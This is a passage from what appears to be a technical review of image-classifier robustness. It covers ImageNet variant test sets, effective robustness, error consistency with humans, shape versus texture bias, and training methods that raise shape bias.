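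ImageNet-A needs the most careful reading. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and the wildlife site iNaturalist, then deleted those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. This filter removed almost nine in ten of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs, leaving 8,925. A limit on how often the same misclassification could recur reduced these to 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 by hand. The ResNet-50 accuracy of 2.2% in the table results from this selection, so it doesn't estimate how well the model classifies wildlife photographs in general.

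Other networks also did badly, although the way the photographs were selected didn't guarantee that they would. AlexNet scored 1.8%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, scored 28.2%. The researchers estimated that people would score about 90%. The photographs therefore exposed weaknesses that many designs share. One was associating feeders with hummingbirds, which Neuhaus and colleagues later confirmed with their own image collection.

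The selection also distorts comparisons between models. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against ordinary accuracy for a large set of models and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score near chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A. A newer model's large gain on this test is therefore partly due to its making different errors from ResNet-50, a 2015 network. Taori, Dave and colleagues concluded that this kind of filtering doesn't necessarily produce harder images.

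ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch most directly test reliance on texture. The workers who labeled the original ImageNet were told to reject paintings and drawings. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues collected such images, mainly from Flickr, using searches like "lighthouse cartoon". Paid workers and then graduate students checked them. For ImageNet-Sketch, introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), Wang, Ge and colleagues searched Google for "sketch of" each category, removed bad results by hand, and added flipped or rotated copies where fewer than 50 images were left.

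AlexNet still got 12% of the sketches right, about 120 times the rate for guessing among 1,000 categories, so it can classify some images without colour or natural texture. When the researchers penalised the network for letting small patches predict the label, its accuracy rose only to 13.1%. This training corrected some mistakes, including an Afghan hound that AlexNet had labelled a mop, presumably because of its fur. The sketches lack natural texture, colour and background, so these scores can't separate dependence on texture from dependence on colour or background.

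### The line and the distance above it

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the regular relation between old and new accuracy by comparing 219 ImageNet models on the old validation images and ImageNetV2. A straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in the new scores when both axes used a probit scale. This scale replaces a percentage with the matching position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. It spreads out differences near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain.

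Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that would produce such a line. Every image has a difficulty and every classifier a skill *s*. If difficulties follow a normal curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and a classifier's chance of success depends on its skill minus the difficulty, its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a share. With *σ* = 1, let the average difficulty rise from 0 on the old images to 0.5 on the new ones. A classifier with skill 1.2 falls from 80% to 69%, and one with skill 0.2 falls from 56% to 42%. The ranking stays the same and the better classifier loses less, as with ResNet-152 and AlexNet.

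Recht and colleagues took better classifiers' smaller drops in accuracy as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy. Their example suggests some caution about that inference, though they present it as an illustration and not as the true explanation. In the example, every image becomes harder by the same amount for both classifiers, and the difference between their drops comes from the shape of the curve.

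The line also provides a baseline. If higher ordinary accuracy by itself brings higher accuracy on new images, then a good score on new images is no proof that a classifier is especially robust. Taori and colleagues therefore define *effective robustness* as the distance above the line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ and $\text{acc}_2$ are a classifier's accuracies on the ordinary and the new images, and *β* is the accuracy on the new images of standard models with the same $\text{acc}_1$. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the ordinary images should get 68.6% on the new ones, according to the formula for ImageNetV2. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 percentage points.

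The gap can shrink even when a model gets worse on the new images. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that training a ResNet-50 on adversarial examples cut the gap between its error rates on ordinary photographs and ImageNet-R from 56.0 to 43.5 percentage points. The gap shrank because error rose more on ordinary photographs (from 7.9% to 25.1%) than on ImageNet-R's renditions (from 63.9% to 68.6%). Taori and colleagues therefore also ask for *relative robustness*, meaning that a technique must raise accuracy on the new images compared with the same model without it.

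They applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some technique meant to make them robust. Almost none of the techniques helped on ImageNetV2, where people do about as well as on the original images. Robustness to artificial damage did not predict effective robustness on ImageNetV2 either, with a correlation of 0.24 for damage like that in ImageNet-C and −0.05 for adversarial examples.

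Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues drew a more favourable conclusion about artificial distortion. Training a ResNet-50 on heavily distorted copies of ImageNet photographs reduced its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. They also found that results on artificial blur tracked results on real blur, which they tested with a separate set of 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Distorting the training images disrupts their texture and fine detail, which helps a classifier with pictures whose texture has changed, but ImageNetV2 consists of photographs with ordinary textures. Taori and colleagues also credit the same distortion training with 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. A classifier can therefore be robust to one kind of change but not another, which a single robustness score would hide.

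In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained. Scores on most of these test sets were correlated, except those on stylised images and adversarial attacks. Shape bias alone could not predict how well a network did across the tests.

### Other collections and other places

ImageNetV2 might be a special case because it imitates the original so closely. Miller and colleagues therefore trained more than 3,000 models on several kinds of image and compared each model's accuracy under familiar and changed conditions. In one test, they trained networks to classify satellite images from 2002–2013, then scored each on images from 2016–2018 by its accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. The line relating the two accuracies explained 98.4% of the variation across 162 models, nearly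 as good a fit as on ImageNetV2. On the small pictures of CIFAR-10, changing a model's size or settings, training it for longer or giving it more images of the same kind moved it along the line but not above it.

The relation is looser for photographs from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes. At new locations with different angles, light and backgrounds, networks that were first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained only on camera-trap images. For the latter, the line accounted for just over half of the variation.

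The relation didn't hold for slides of breast tissue from a hospital that had supplied no training images. Networks that were 95% accurate on slides from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. Averaging over ten training runs didn't remove this spread. Staining and imaging account for much of the difference between hospitals. Some kinds of artificial noise on CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation. In a simple mathematical model that Miller and colleagues propose, the relation depends on how the shift changes the way measurements of an image vary together, so one can't assume a linear relation for a new application.

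These experiments compare familiar with unfamiliar images of one type, so they do not test whether a better ImageNet score helps with a different task. According to Recht and colleagues, Simon Kornblith and colleagues found that better ImageNet models usually did better on other image collections too, again in a roughly linear way. Kornblith and colleagues retrained each network on the new collection first, so their finding is about how useful the learned features are as a starting point. A classifier used without retraining may do much worse.

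Image classifiers can make more errors on pictures from a new country even if nothing else changes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from 200,000 Google StreetView pictures of storefronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada, then tested them on pictures that differed in one property at a time. Pictures from other years or from an older camera made little difference, but error rates roughly doubled on storefronts in France. None of the methods for varying the training images helped much with the French storefronts. French shops differ in architecture and design, and distorting the texture of training images doesn't reproduce those differences.

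The storefront networks were trained on North American shops rather than ImageNet, so the doubling was not measured on ImageNet classifiers. But ImageNet is also geographically imbalanced, which Taori and colleagues mention as a known flaw, and none of its six companion sets was built to measure that imbalance.

### More robust, or more familiar?

In the survey by Taori and colleagues, only training on much larger and more varied datasets raised models above the line on several test sets. The survey predates CLIP, so it includes no models trained on captions, but it does include some trained on up to a billion Instagram pictures with hashtags. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A large network trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points instead of the predicted 8.6. On ImageNet-R, extra data increased effective robustness by up to 29.1 points.

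A gain that large on paintings and toys could mean that the models have learned what a lighthouse looks like in any medium, or that they had already learned from pictures of painted lighthouses. Instagram contains many renditions, as Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues point out, whereas ImageNet excludes them. The small gain on ImageNetV2 fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it, since an 11-point loss leaves less to recover than a 56-point loss.

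One experiment comes close to separating the effect of more training images from the effect of including renditions. The researchers first trained a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet collection, which has about ten times as many photographs as the standard training set but the same rule against drawings. Its error on ImageNet-R fell only from 63.9% to 62.8%, while the same kind of training raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs, from 2.2% to 11.4%. More photographs of the usual kind evidently do little to help a network recognise renditions. The comparison with Instagram is still imperfect because Instagram also supplied far more images. Removing the renditions from a web collection and training on the rest would be a cleaner test.

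Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's training images, and on fewer categories. Accuracy fell in each case, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 didn't change. The number of images also can't fully explain the effect of larger collections on robustness, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google ended up slightly below the line.

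Having seen similar images only partly explains how well a network classifies unusual ones. The network trained on distorted photographs improved by more than 10 points on ImageNet-R without any extra paintings or drawings. When Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on four-fifths of ImageNet-A, it got no better on the remaining fifth. But those four-fifths are only about 6,000 images, chosen to cover a variety of classifier errors, so they may have had little in common for the network to learn.

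If a classifier was trained on web pictures that include sketches, ImageNet-Sketch is no longer a distribution shift for it, so a high score is weak evidence of how well it would handle a kind of picture missing from its training data. Whether the classifier learned from sketches hardly matters to someone who just needs a program that recognises them.

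## Surveys of many models: do higher scores bring more human-like vision?

A network trained on web images may recognise as many sketches as a person does but fail on different ones. To find out whether better classifiers are also more like people, researchers have compared the ImageNet accuracy of dozens or hundreds of trained models with some measure of how closely each model resembles human or monkey vision. Shape bias tends to rise with accuracy across designs, but two surveys by overlapping teams found that the most accurate networks resembled people or monkeys less than some weaker ones did.

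### Errors on the same images

Two observers can have the same accuracy and make entirely different mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured *error consistency*, which is how often two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone predict:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

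Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which the observers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from their accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ if their errors were unrelated.

Suppose each observer gets 80 of 100 images right. By chance alone, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If 12 of their 20 errors fall on the same images, they agree on 84 images, and κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. κ would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same 20 images, and 0 if they shared only 4 errors. The calculation ignores which wrong answers they gave, so a person who calls a cat's silhouette a dog and a network that calls it a bottle count as agreeing.

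If κ is near 0, the two observers probably work differently. A high κ is weaker evidence that they work alike, because some pictures, such as the silhouette of a curled-up cat, are hard for almost any method.

The researchers first applied the measure to 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. On the cue-conflict images from the original texture-bias experiment, people had an average κ of 0.33 with one another. ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.07 with people, and AlexNet had 0.08. The researchers also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections that had the best record at predicting activity in the primate visual system. Its κ was also 0.07 with people, but 0.71 with ResNet-50.

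The relation between ImageNet accuracy and human-like errors depended on the images. Error consistency with people rose with accuracy for silhouettes, where accuracy accounted for about a quarter of the variation, but fell for ordinary ImageNet photographs. It was unrelated to accuracy for cue-conflict images and line drawings. The trends are less certain than they appear from the reported statistics, because the analysis counts every pairing of a network with a person as a separate observation. The silhouette trend is based on 160 data points but only 16 networks, and the trend for ordinary photographs compares those networks with only two people.

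Error consistency also depends partly on accuracy. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. If a person gets 80 of 100 images right and a network gets 99, they agree on at most 81 images, even if the person also misses the one image the network gets wrong. Agreement expected by chance is 79.4%, so κ can't exceed 0.08. Some decline in κ among the most accurate models is therefore built into the measure. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) mentions a proposal to rescale κ between its lowest and highest possible values, but most studies use the original version.

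### The accuracy gap narrows faster than the error gap

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger comparison, using 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, rotated photographs and photographs with noise or reduced contrast. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory. As in the earlier experiments, they saw each image only briefly and chose among 16 categories. Several people saw the same images, which is necessary for comparing errors.

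The 52 models included 24 standard convolutional networks, five vision transformers, CLIP, and several networks trained on hundreds of millions of images. The best models were more accurate than people on average across the 17 sets. The size of the training set mattered more than the model's design. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained with 300 million extra images, beat people by a wide margin. However, the people saw each picture only briefly and might have done better with more time.

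On 12 of the image sets, the models were more accurate than people, but more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and heavily blurred photographs), people were still more accurate, and a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly. Models with large training sets, especially CLIP, came closer to people in both accuracy and error consistency.

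The limit on κ may explain part of this contrast. A network that is less accurate than people can become more consistent with them as its accuracy approaches theirs, while one that is already more accurate makes fewer errors that could match theirs. The limit can't explain all of the contrast, because the networks agreed closely with one another on many images where they disagreed with people.

It is unclear why CLIP's errors were more human-like. A large training set isn't enough, since Noisy Student learned from a similar number of images and had poor error consistency with people. The researchers also used CLIP to relabel the ImageNet training set and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, but it became no more robust. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's caption-based method did badly on the altered images. They concluded that the model's design and training method work in combination.

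Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same images. If so, two networks of the same design should disagree when they learn from different images. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on ImageNet and one of the same design trained on its stylised version agreed much less than ResNet-50 and VGG-16 did after training on the same photographs. But what networks have in common can't all be shortcuts. According to *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, earlier studies found that structure shared by many networks matches activity in the human visual cortex better than structure found in only one.

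Later work has mostly confirmed the gap between models' errors and people's. In *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images for testing models trained on web data, error consistency between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared error consistency at several levels of distortion and found that people were more consistent with one another than with almost any model.

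The most recent survey, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), tested 45 models, ranging from image networks to commercial chatbots, on 80 silhouettes from the original texture-bias experiment, using its published human answers. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the human participants, but only four of those were as consistent with people's errors as people were with one another's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four. The correlation between the models' rankings on accuracy and on error consistency was only 0.38. SigLIP, which did well on the visual anagrams, was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors. CLIP was about as accurate as people and nearly as consistent with them as they were with one another.

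These results seem to contradict those of Kato, He and colleagues, whose networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes, but the tests were quite different. Athreya and Malladi gave models only 16 possible answers, and for the image networks they built a reference for each category from other silhouettes, which removed much of the difficulty of an unfamiliar style. The original images and answers have also been public for years, so some commercial models may have been trained on them. With only 80 images, each model's score is imprecise.

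Success on silhouettes doesn't reliably carry over to other tasks either. Athreya and Malladi also tested the models on picking the odd one out of three colours or objects, and on counting the colours in a chart. Correlations between the models' rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

### Shape bias across designs and within one design

*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (Oliveira, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) measured shape bias in 624 ImageNet models, both convolutional networks and transformers. Their top-1 accuracy ranged from about 60% to 90% and their shape bias from about 10% to 60%. More accurate models tended to have a higher shape bias, but the correlation was 0.45, so accuracy accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in shape bias. The most accurate model, a version of Noisy Student, also had the highest shape bias, at just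 over 60%. It was trained on many more images than most of the others, so its accuracy may not be the reason for its high shape bias.

Shape bias is a poor measure of how well a network recognises shapes, but the researchers also examined responses in each network's second-to-last layer. They measured how closely these responses matched within pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and within pairs with the same texture but different shapes. From this they estimated the share of the layer devoted to each cue. More accurate networks tended to devote more of the layer to shape relative to texture (correlation 0.57). This balance also correlated with ordinary shape bias (0.66), although the two measures used different images.

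Oliveira and colleagues also report that networks lose texture units about as fast as they gain shape units, and conclude that the two cues compete. Some of this trade-off comes from the calculation, because the shares for shape, texture and everything else must add up to 100%. The separate scores of REFINED-BIAS have no such constraint.

The overall trend is much stronger in some types of model than in others. The correlation between accuracy and shape bias was 0.78 among ResNeXts, a family of convolutional networks, but 0.22 among standard vision transformers, which is too weak to distinguish from chance.

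The relation was reversed among Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 ResNet-50s, none of which were trained on images from outside ImageNet. Models with higher shape bias tended to have lower accuracy on ImageNet's validation images and on ImageNetV2. This is probably due in part to adversarial training, which raises shape bias and reduces ordinary accuracy.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose two networks of an older design have accuracies of 76% and 74% and shape biases of 20% and 30%, while two of a newer design have accuracies of 84% and 82% and shape biases of 40% and 50%. Within each design, the network with more shape bias is less accurate, but across all four networks, accuracy and shape bias tend to rise together. A survey of many designs is therefore not enough to predict how raising a particular network's shape bias would affect its accuracy.

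Gavrikov and Keuper mainly asked whether likeness to people predicts robustness. Besides shape bias, they filtered images to measure how well each network could use coarse or fine detail alone. They also measured the *critical band*, the range of detail sizes at which added noise harms recognition. Networks have a wider band than the narrow one people use to recognise objects, so noise that doesn't affect people can cause networks to fail.

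None of the other properties predicted accuracy on every kind of test either. Among adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias of about 50% were best at classifying sketches and renditions and at resisting adversarial attacks, and those with a stronger shape bias did worse. Among the other networks, shape bias was moderately related only to accuracy on sketches, renditions and stylised images. The property that went with better results on most tests was the ability to classify images from fine detail that looks like noise to a person. Even the network that was best at this recognised only about 9% of such images, so none of the networks can be relying mainly on this ability to classify photographs.

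### Which parts of an image matter

A network might make human-like errors while using different parts of the picture. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared the image regions that matter to 84 networks with those that matter to people.

The human data came mainly from ClickMe, an online game. A player selected the parts of a photograph that seemed most useful for recognising the object, and those parts appeared on a blank canvas until the network VGG-16 could identify the object. The researchers averaged many players' choices to make a map of important regions for each of nearly 200,000 ImageNet images. People favoured animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel. For the networks, the researchers calculated how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output.

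They then correlated the two maps for each image and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps of two groups of people. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, came closest to people, at 38% of the human level. More accurate networks scored lower. ConvNeXt, which had the highest ImageNet accuracy (85.8%), reached only 22%, the same as BagNet-33, whose accuracy was 63%.

Some of these scores reflect little more than a preference for the centre of the image. A single map averaged over all the images, which mostly marks the centre, matched people's maps for individual images better than half of the networks did. The players may also have learned to select whatever helped their partner, VGG-16. However, the researchers found the same decline with maps for 200 images from an earlier version of the game in which both players were people.

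The network maps are a weaker part of the evidence. They show where a tiny change in the pixels would affect the output, which may not be where the network gets most of its information. For example, if a network already assigns nearly all its probability to "cat", small changes to the cat's face may hardly affect the output. Newer networks also differ from older ones in design and training, so the maps may be more informative for some networks than for others.

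A third experiment avoided this problem. Fel and colleagues revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels in each of 200 photographs, on a background of visual noise. The 199 participants had about half a second to decide whether there was an animal. The researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more of the picture appeared. More accurate ImageNet networks again tended to be less like people. But the closest match was BagNet-33, which, unlike people, can't use the arrangement of an image's parts, so this test evidently misses an important difference.

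### Predicting activity in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have also used networks to model the inferotemporal cortex, a region of the primate brain involved in recognising objects. Early studies found that the more accurately a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in this region. One reported a correlation of 0.92, although the relation was already weaker among the best networks.

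Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this trend had reversed. They first examined the results of 104 networks on Brain-Score, a public benchmark for predicting neural activity. In all three of its data sets for inferotemporal cortex, newer networks with high ImageNet accuracy predicted the neurons' activity less well than earlier networks.

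They then tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys. While a monkey looked at a fixed point, the researchers showed it the same photograph many times in different positions to measure how the neurons responded to each part. For each network, they fitted a formula that predicts a neuron's response from the network's features, then tested it on images left out of the fitting. They used whichever layer gave the best predictions. The predictions again got worse as ImageNet accuracy rose, including for transformers and for networks trained on larger datasets, with adversarial training or without labels. In accurate networks, the features that best fitted the neurons often responded strongly to the background, whereas the neurons responded to faces, objects and things associated with faces.

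The recordings cover many positions but only 14 photographs per monkey, and the neurons came from areas that the researchers had located by their response to faces. ImageNet has no "face" category, so these neurons may be an unfavourable test of ImageNet networks. The match also declined on Brain-Score's three data sets, which used other images, so faces are less likely to explain the whole result. The decline is in the best match available at each level of accuracy, and individual networks can fall well below that. In the one pair of networks that Linsley and colleagues single out in the text, a small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons as well as a large ResNet with 84.9%.

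*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) states a broader version of their conclusion in its title. But even if high-scoring networks have become less like the brain, this may not be because they use texture more, since the visual system also responds to texture. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, neurons' responses guided two image generators, one that makes textures without coherent objects and one that makes realistic objects. Neurons at earlier stages of the visual system responded better to the textures. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, responses favoured texture at first and features of objects later. How closely a network matches these neurons may therefore depend on whether it has to predict the early or late part of their response.

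### Why the surveys disagree

The surveys differ in what they mean by likeness as well as in the networks they include.

| Survey | Networks | Measure of likeness | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2020 | 16 convolutional networks | Error consistency | Flat, rising or falling with ImageNet accuracy, depending on the images |
| Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 | 52 of several types | Error consistency | Rises with accuracy on the altered images in 5 sets, but not in 12 |
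| Oliveira and colleagues | 624 of many designs | Shape bias | Rises with ImageNet accuracy |
| Gavrikov and Keuper | 48 ResNet-50s | Shape bias | Falls as ImageNet accuracy rises |
| Fel and colleagues | 84 of several types | Important image regions | Falls above DenseNet-121's accuracy |
| Linsley and colleagues | 135 of several types | Prediction of neurons | Falls as ImageNet accuracy rises |

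Whether a network seems human-like can depend on the measure. In the 2021 study, networks with stronger adversarial training had a shape bias closer to people's but coped worse with ordinary image damage. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut the accuracy of such networks by 50%, far more than people's. Brain-Score, which measures the match with neurons, is no better as a general measure. The 2020 study found at most a weak relation between Brain-Score and error consistency. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* found no correlation between Brain-Score and how well networks' groupings of textures matched the categories people use.

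The studies disagree partly because they cover different ranges of accuracy. Those that start with weak networks are likely to find improvement, since a network that recognises hardly anything can't match people in much else. Fel and colleagues found the decline only in networks more accurate than DenseNet-121. But this can't explain why, over much the same range of accuracy, shape bias rises while the image regions networks rely on become less like those people rely on. Both trends can be real, since a network could follow a cat's outline when its texture is misleading and still depend on the sofa more than people do.

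The effect of training data is the hardest to separate out, because the most accurate models have often learned from far more images. But more data doesn't always make a model more human-like. Gavrikov and Keuper mention a ResNet-50 that learned from about 100 million additional unlabeled images. It did better than the standard version on most tests, but its shape bias was still 21%.

### What a correlation can't settle

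The 624 models in the survey by Oliveira and colleagues provide much less evidence than 624 independent experiments would, because related models usually share a design and much of their training method. Of these models, 89 were ResNets and 42 belonged to a single family of transformers. If one popular training method raises both accuracy and shape bias, it can produce a strong correlation between them even if neither causes the other. Gavrikov and Keuper kept the design fixed, which rules out differences in design as an explanation, but their models still differed in many aspects of training.

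For the same reason, the declines found by Fel, Linsley and their colleagues don't prove that pursuing accuracy makes networks less human-like, although such a reversal would fit some versions of Goodhart's law. The decline is also avoidable, since both teams made networks more human-like with "harmonised" training on human maps, which in the first study also raised ImageNet accuracy.

Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. Recent networks may exploit shortcuts in ImageNet, or they may have become better than people at the task and so use information that people miss. The second explanation is plausible for some categories, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, which ImageNet labels separately. The two breeds look very similar except for their ears, which are upright in the Norwich and folded in the Norfolk. Someone who doesn't know this might click on the dog's eyes and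 nose, while a good classifier should use the ears. A lower match with human maps would then reflect skill, but a network that relies on the grass could get the same low score. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to change the ears and the grass separately and see which change alters the network's answer.

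## Experiments that change how a classifier is trained

Surveys compare finished models that differ in many ways. To test what causes a difference in behaviour, researchers train the same network design several times, changing only one part of the training. Several such changes greatly increase shape bias, but they often lower ImageNet accuracy somewhat. Their effects on robustness and on the ability to recognise whole objects vary by method.

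### Photographs in the style of paintings

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* measured ResNet-50's texture bias and also tried to remove it. It introduced Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph is given the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. One picture of a lemur may have thick brushstrokes and another fine hatching. The lemur's contours mostly survive, but its fur no longer helps to predict the label, because any style can be applied to any category.

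BagNets, which classify an image using only small patches, show how much local information remains after stylising. BagNet-9 reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ordinary photographs but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised ones, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. Stylising therefore removes most of the information in a nine-pixel patch. Larger patches retain more information, since BagNet-33 still reached 48.9% on stylised images without using the arrangement of its patches. A network can thus do fairly well on Stylized-ImageNet by using local shape.

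Training on stylised images alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The cue-conflict test images also come from style transfer, so the network might simply have become used to their look. To reduce this risk, the researchers used a different style-transfer method to make the training images.

They also measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on object detection, the task of finding objects in a scene and drawing a box around each:

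| Training images for ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.13% | 70.7 |
| Stylised images | 60.18% | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.59% | 74.0 |
| Both, then photographs again | 76.72% | 75.1 |

The network with the 81% shape bias is the one in the second row, which lost 16 points of ImageNet accuracy. The last network beat the standard one by 0.6 points, but it also had much more training. It started from weights already trained on ImageNet, then was trained on the combined images for 45 passes and on the photographs for another 60. The extra training alone could explain the 0.6 points. The gain in detection is larger and harder to explain this way.

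The network trained only on stylised images was more accurate than the standard one on images with noise, reduced contrast and most other distortions, although it had not been trained on them. It was not more accurate on blurred images, and the researchers suspected that this was because paintings contain too much fine detail and the network relied on sharp edges. Joint training without the final stage cut the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs, from 76.7% to 69.3%. It helped with 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, including three kinds of blur.

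They attributed this robustness to shape, since noise and snow easily disturb a surface pattern but leave the object's shape fairly stable. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't establish it because stylising images changes more than how useful texture is.

### Cropping, colour and blur

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for the source of texture bias in ordinary training. They first tested whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn than texture. Using images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter, they trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small ones. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. This suggests that the bias comes mainly from ImageNet training rather than the networks' design.

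Random cropping may make networks rely less on shape. Standard training enlarges a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, so the network may get a cat's flank without the rest of the cat. When Hermann and colleagues used the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%, probably because random crops also give the network more varied training images.

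They then altered the training photographs in ways a person might encounter, such as changed colours and blur. Each row of this table adds one change to those above it. "Shape answers" is the share of all cue-conflict images for which the network named the shape.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | ImageNet top-1 | ImageNet-Sketch top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
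| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape bias doesn't come only from getting worse at textures. Colour distortion and blur did not lower ImageNet accuracy and brought most of the improvement on sketches. The changes in the last three rows doubled shape bias again, but they lowered ImageNet accuracy by almost 6 points and raised sketch accuracy by only 1.5 points. The general loss of accuracy may hide some further benefit for sketches, but anyone choosing a network to classify sketches would gain little from these later changes.

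Changing what the network learns to predict mattered less. SimCLR, a method that needs no labels, trains a network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same photograph. Its shape bias was 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for training on labels. Hermann and colleagues got 40.4% when they trained on labels with SimCLR's alterations, so the alterations explain the difference.

Another network was trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, and its shape bias was 32.3%. This shape bias was higher than the standard network's mainly because the rotation network identified textures much less often (29.8% against 48.2%). It identified shapes only slightly more often (14.2% against 13.5%).

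A standard ResNet-50 encodes shape information even though it rarely uses it to classify images. Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's last grid of features, and the classifier identified the shape in conflict images with 66.2% accuracy, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Training methods that raise shape bias may therefore work partly by giving more weight to features that the network would have learned anyway.

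### Does shape bias cause robustness?

Stylising makes texture a poor guide to the label, but it also exposes a network to an enormous variety of colours and surfaces. Either could make the network more robust. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*

The researchers trained versions of ResNet-18, a small relative of ResNet-50, on 20 ImageNet categories. Some networks were trained on edge maps, which are white contours on black that keep the shape and remove the texture but don't vary in style. Others were trained on edge maps with painted styles, or on a half-and-half blend of a stylised edge map and the original photograph, which restores much of the texture. The researchers then trained each network further on its altered images together with ordinary photographs. All the networks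 reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs, so a difference on damaged ones can't come from a difference in general accuracy.

| Training images | Shape answers, of 100 | Texture answers, of 100 | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
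| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

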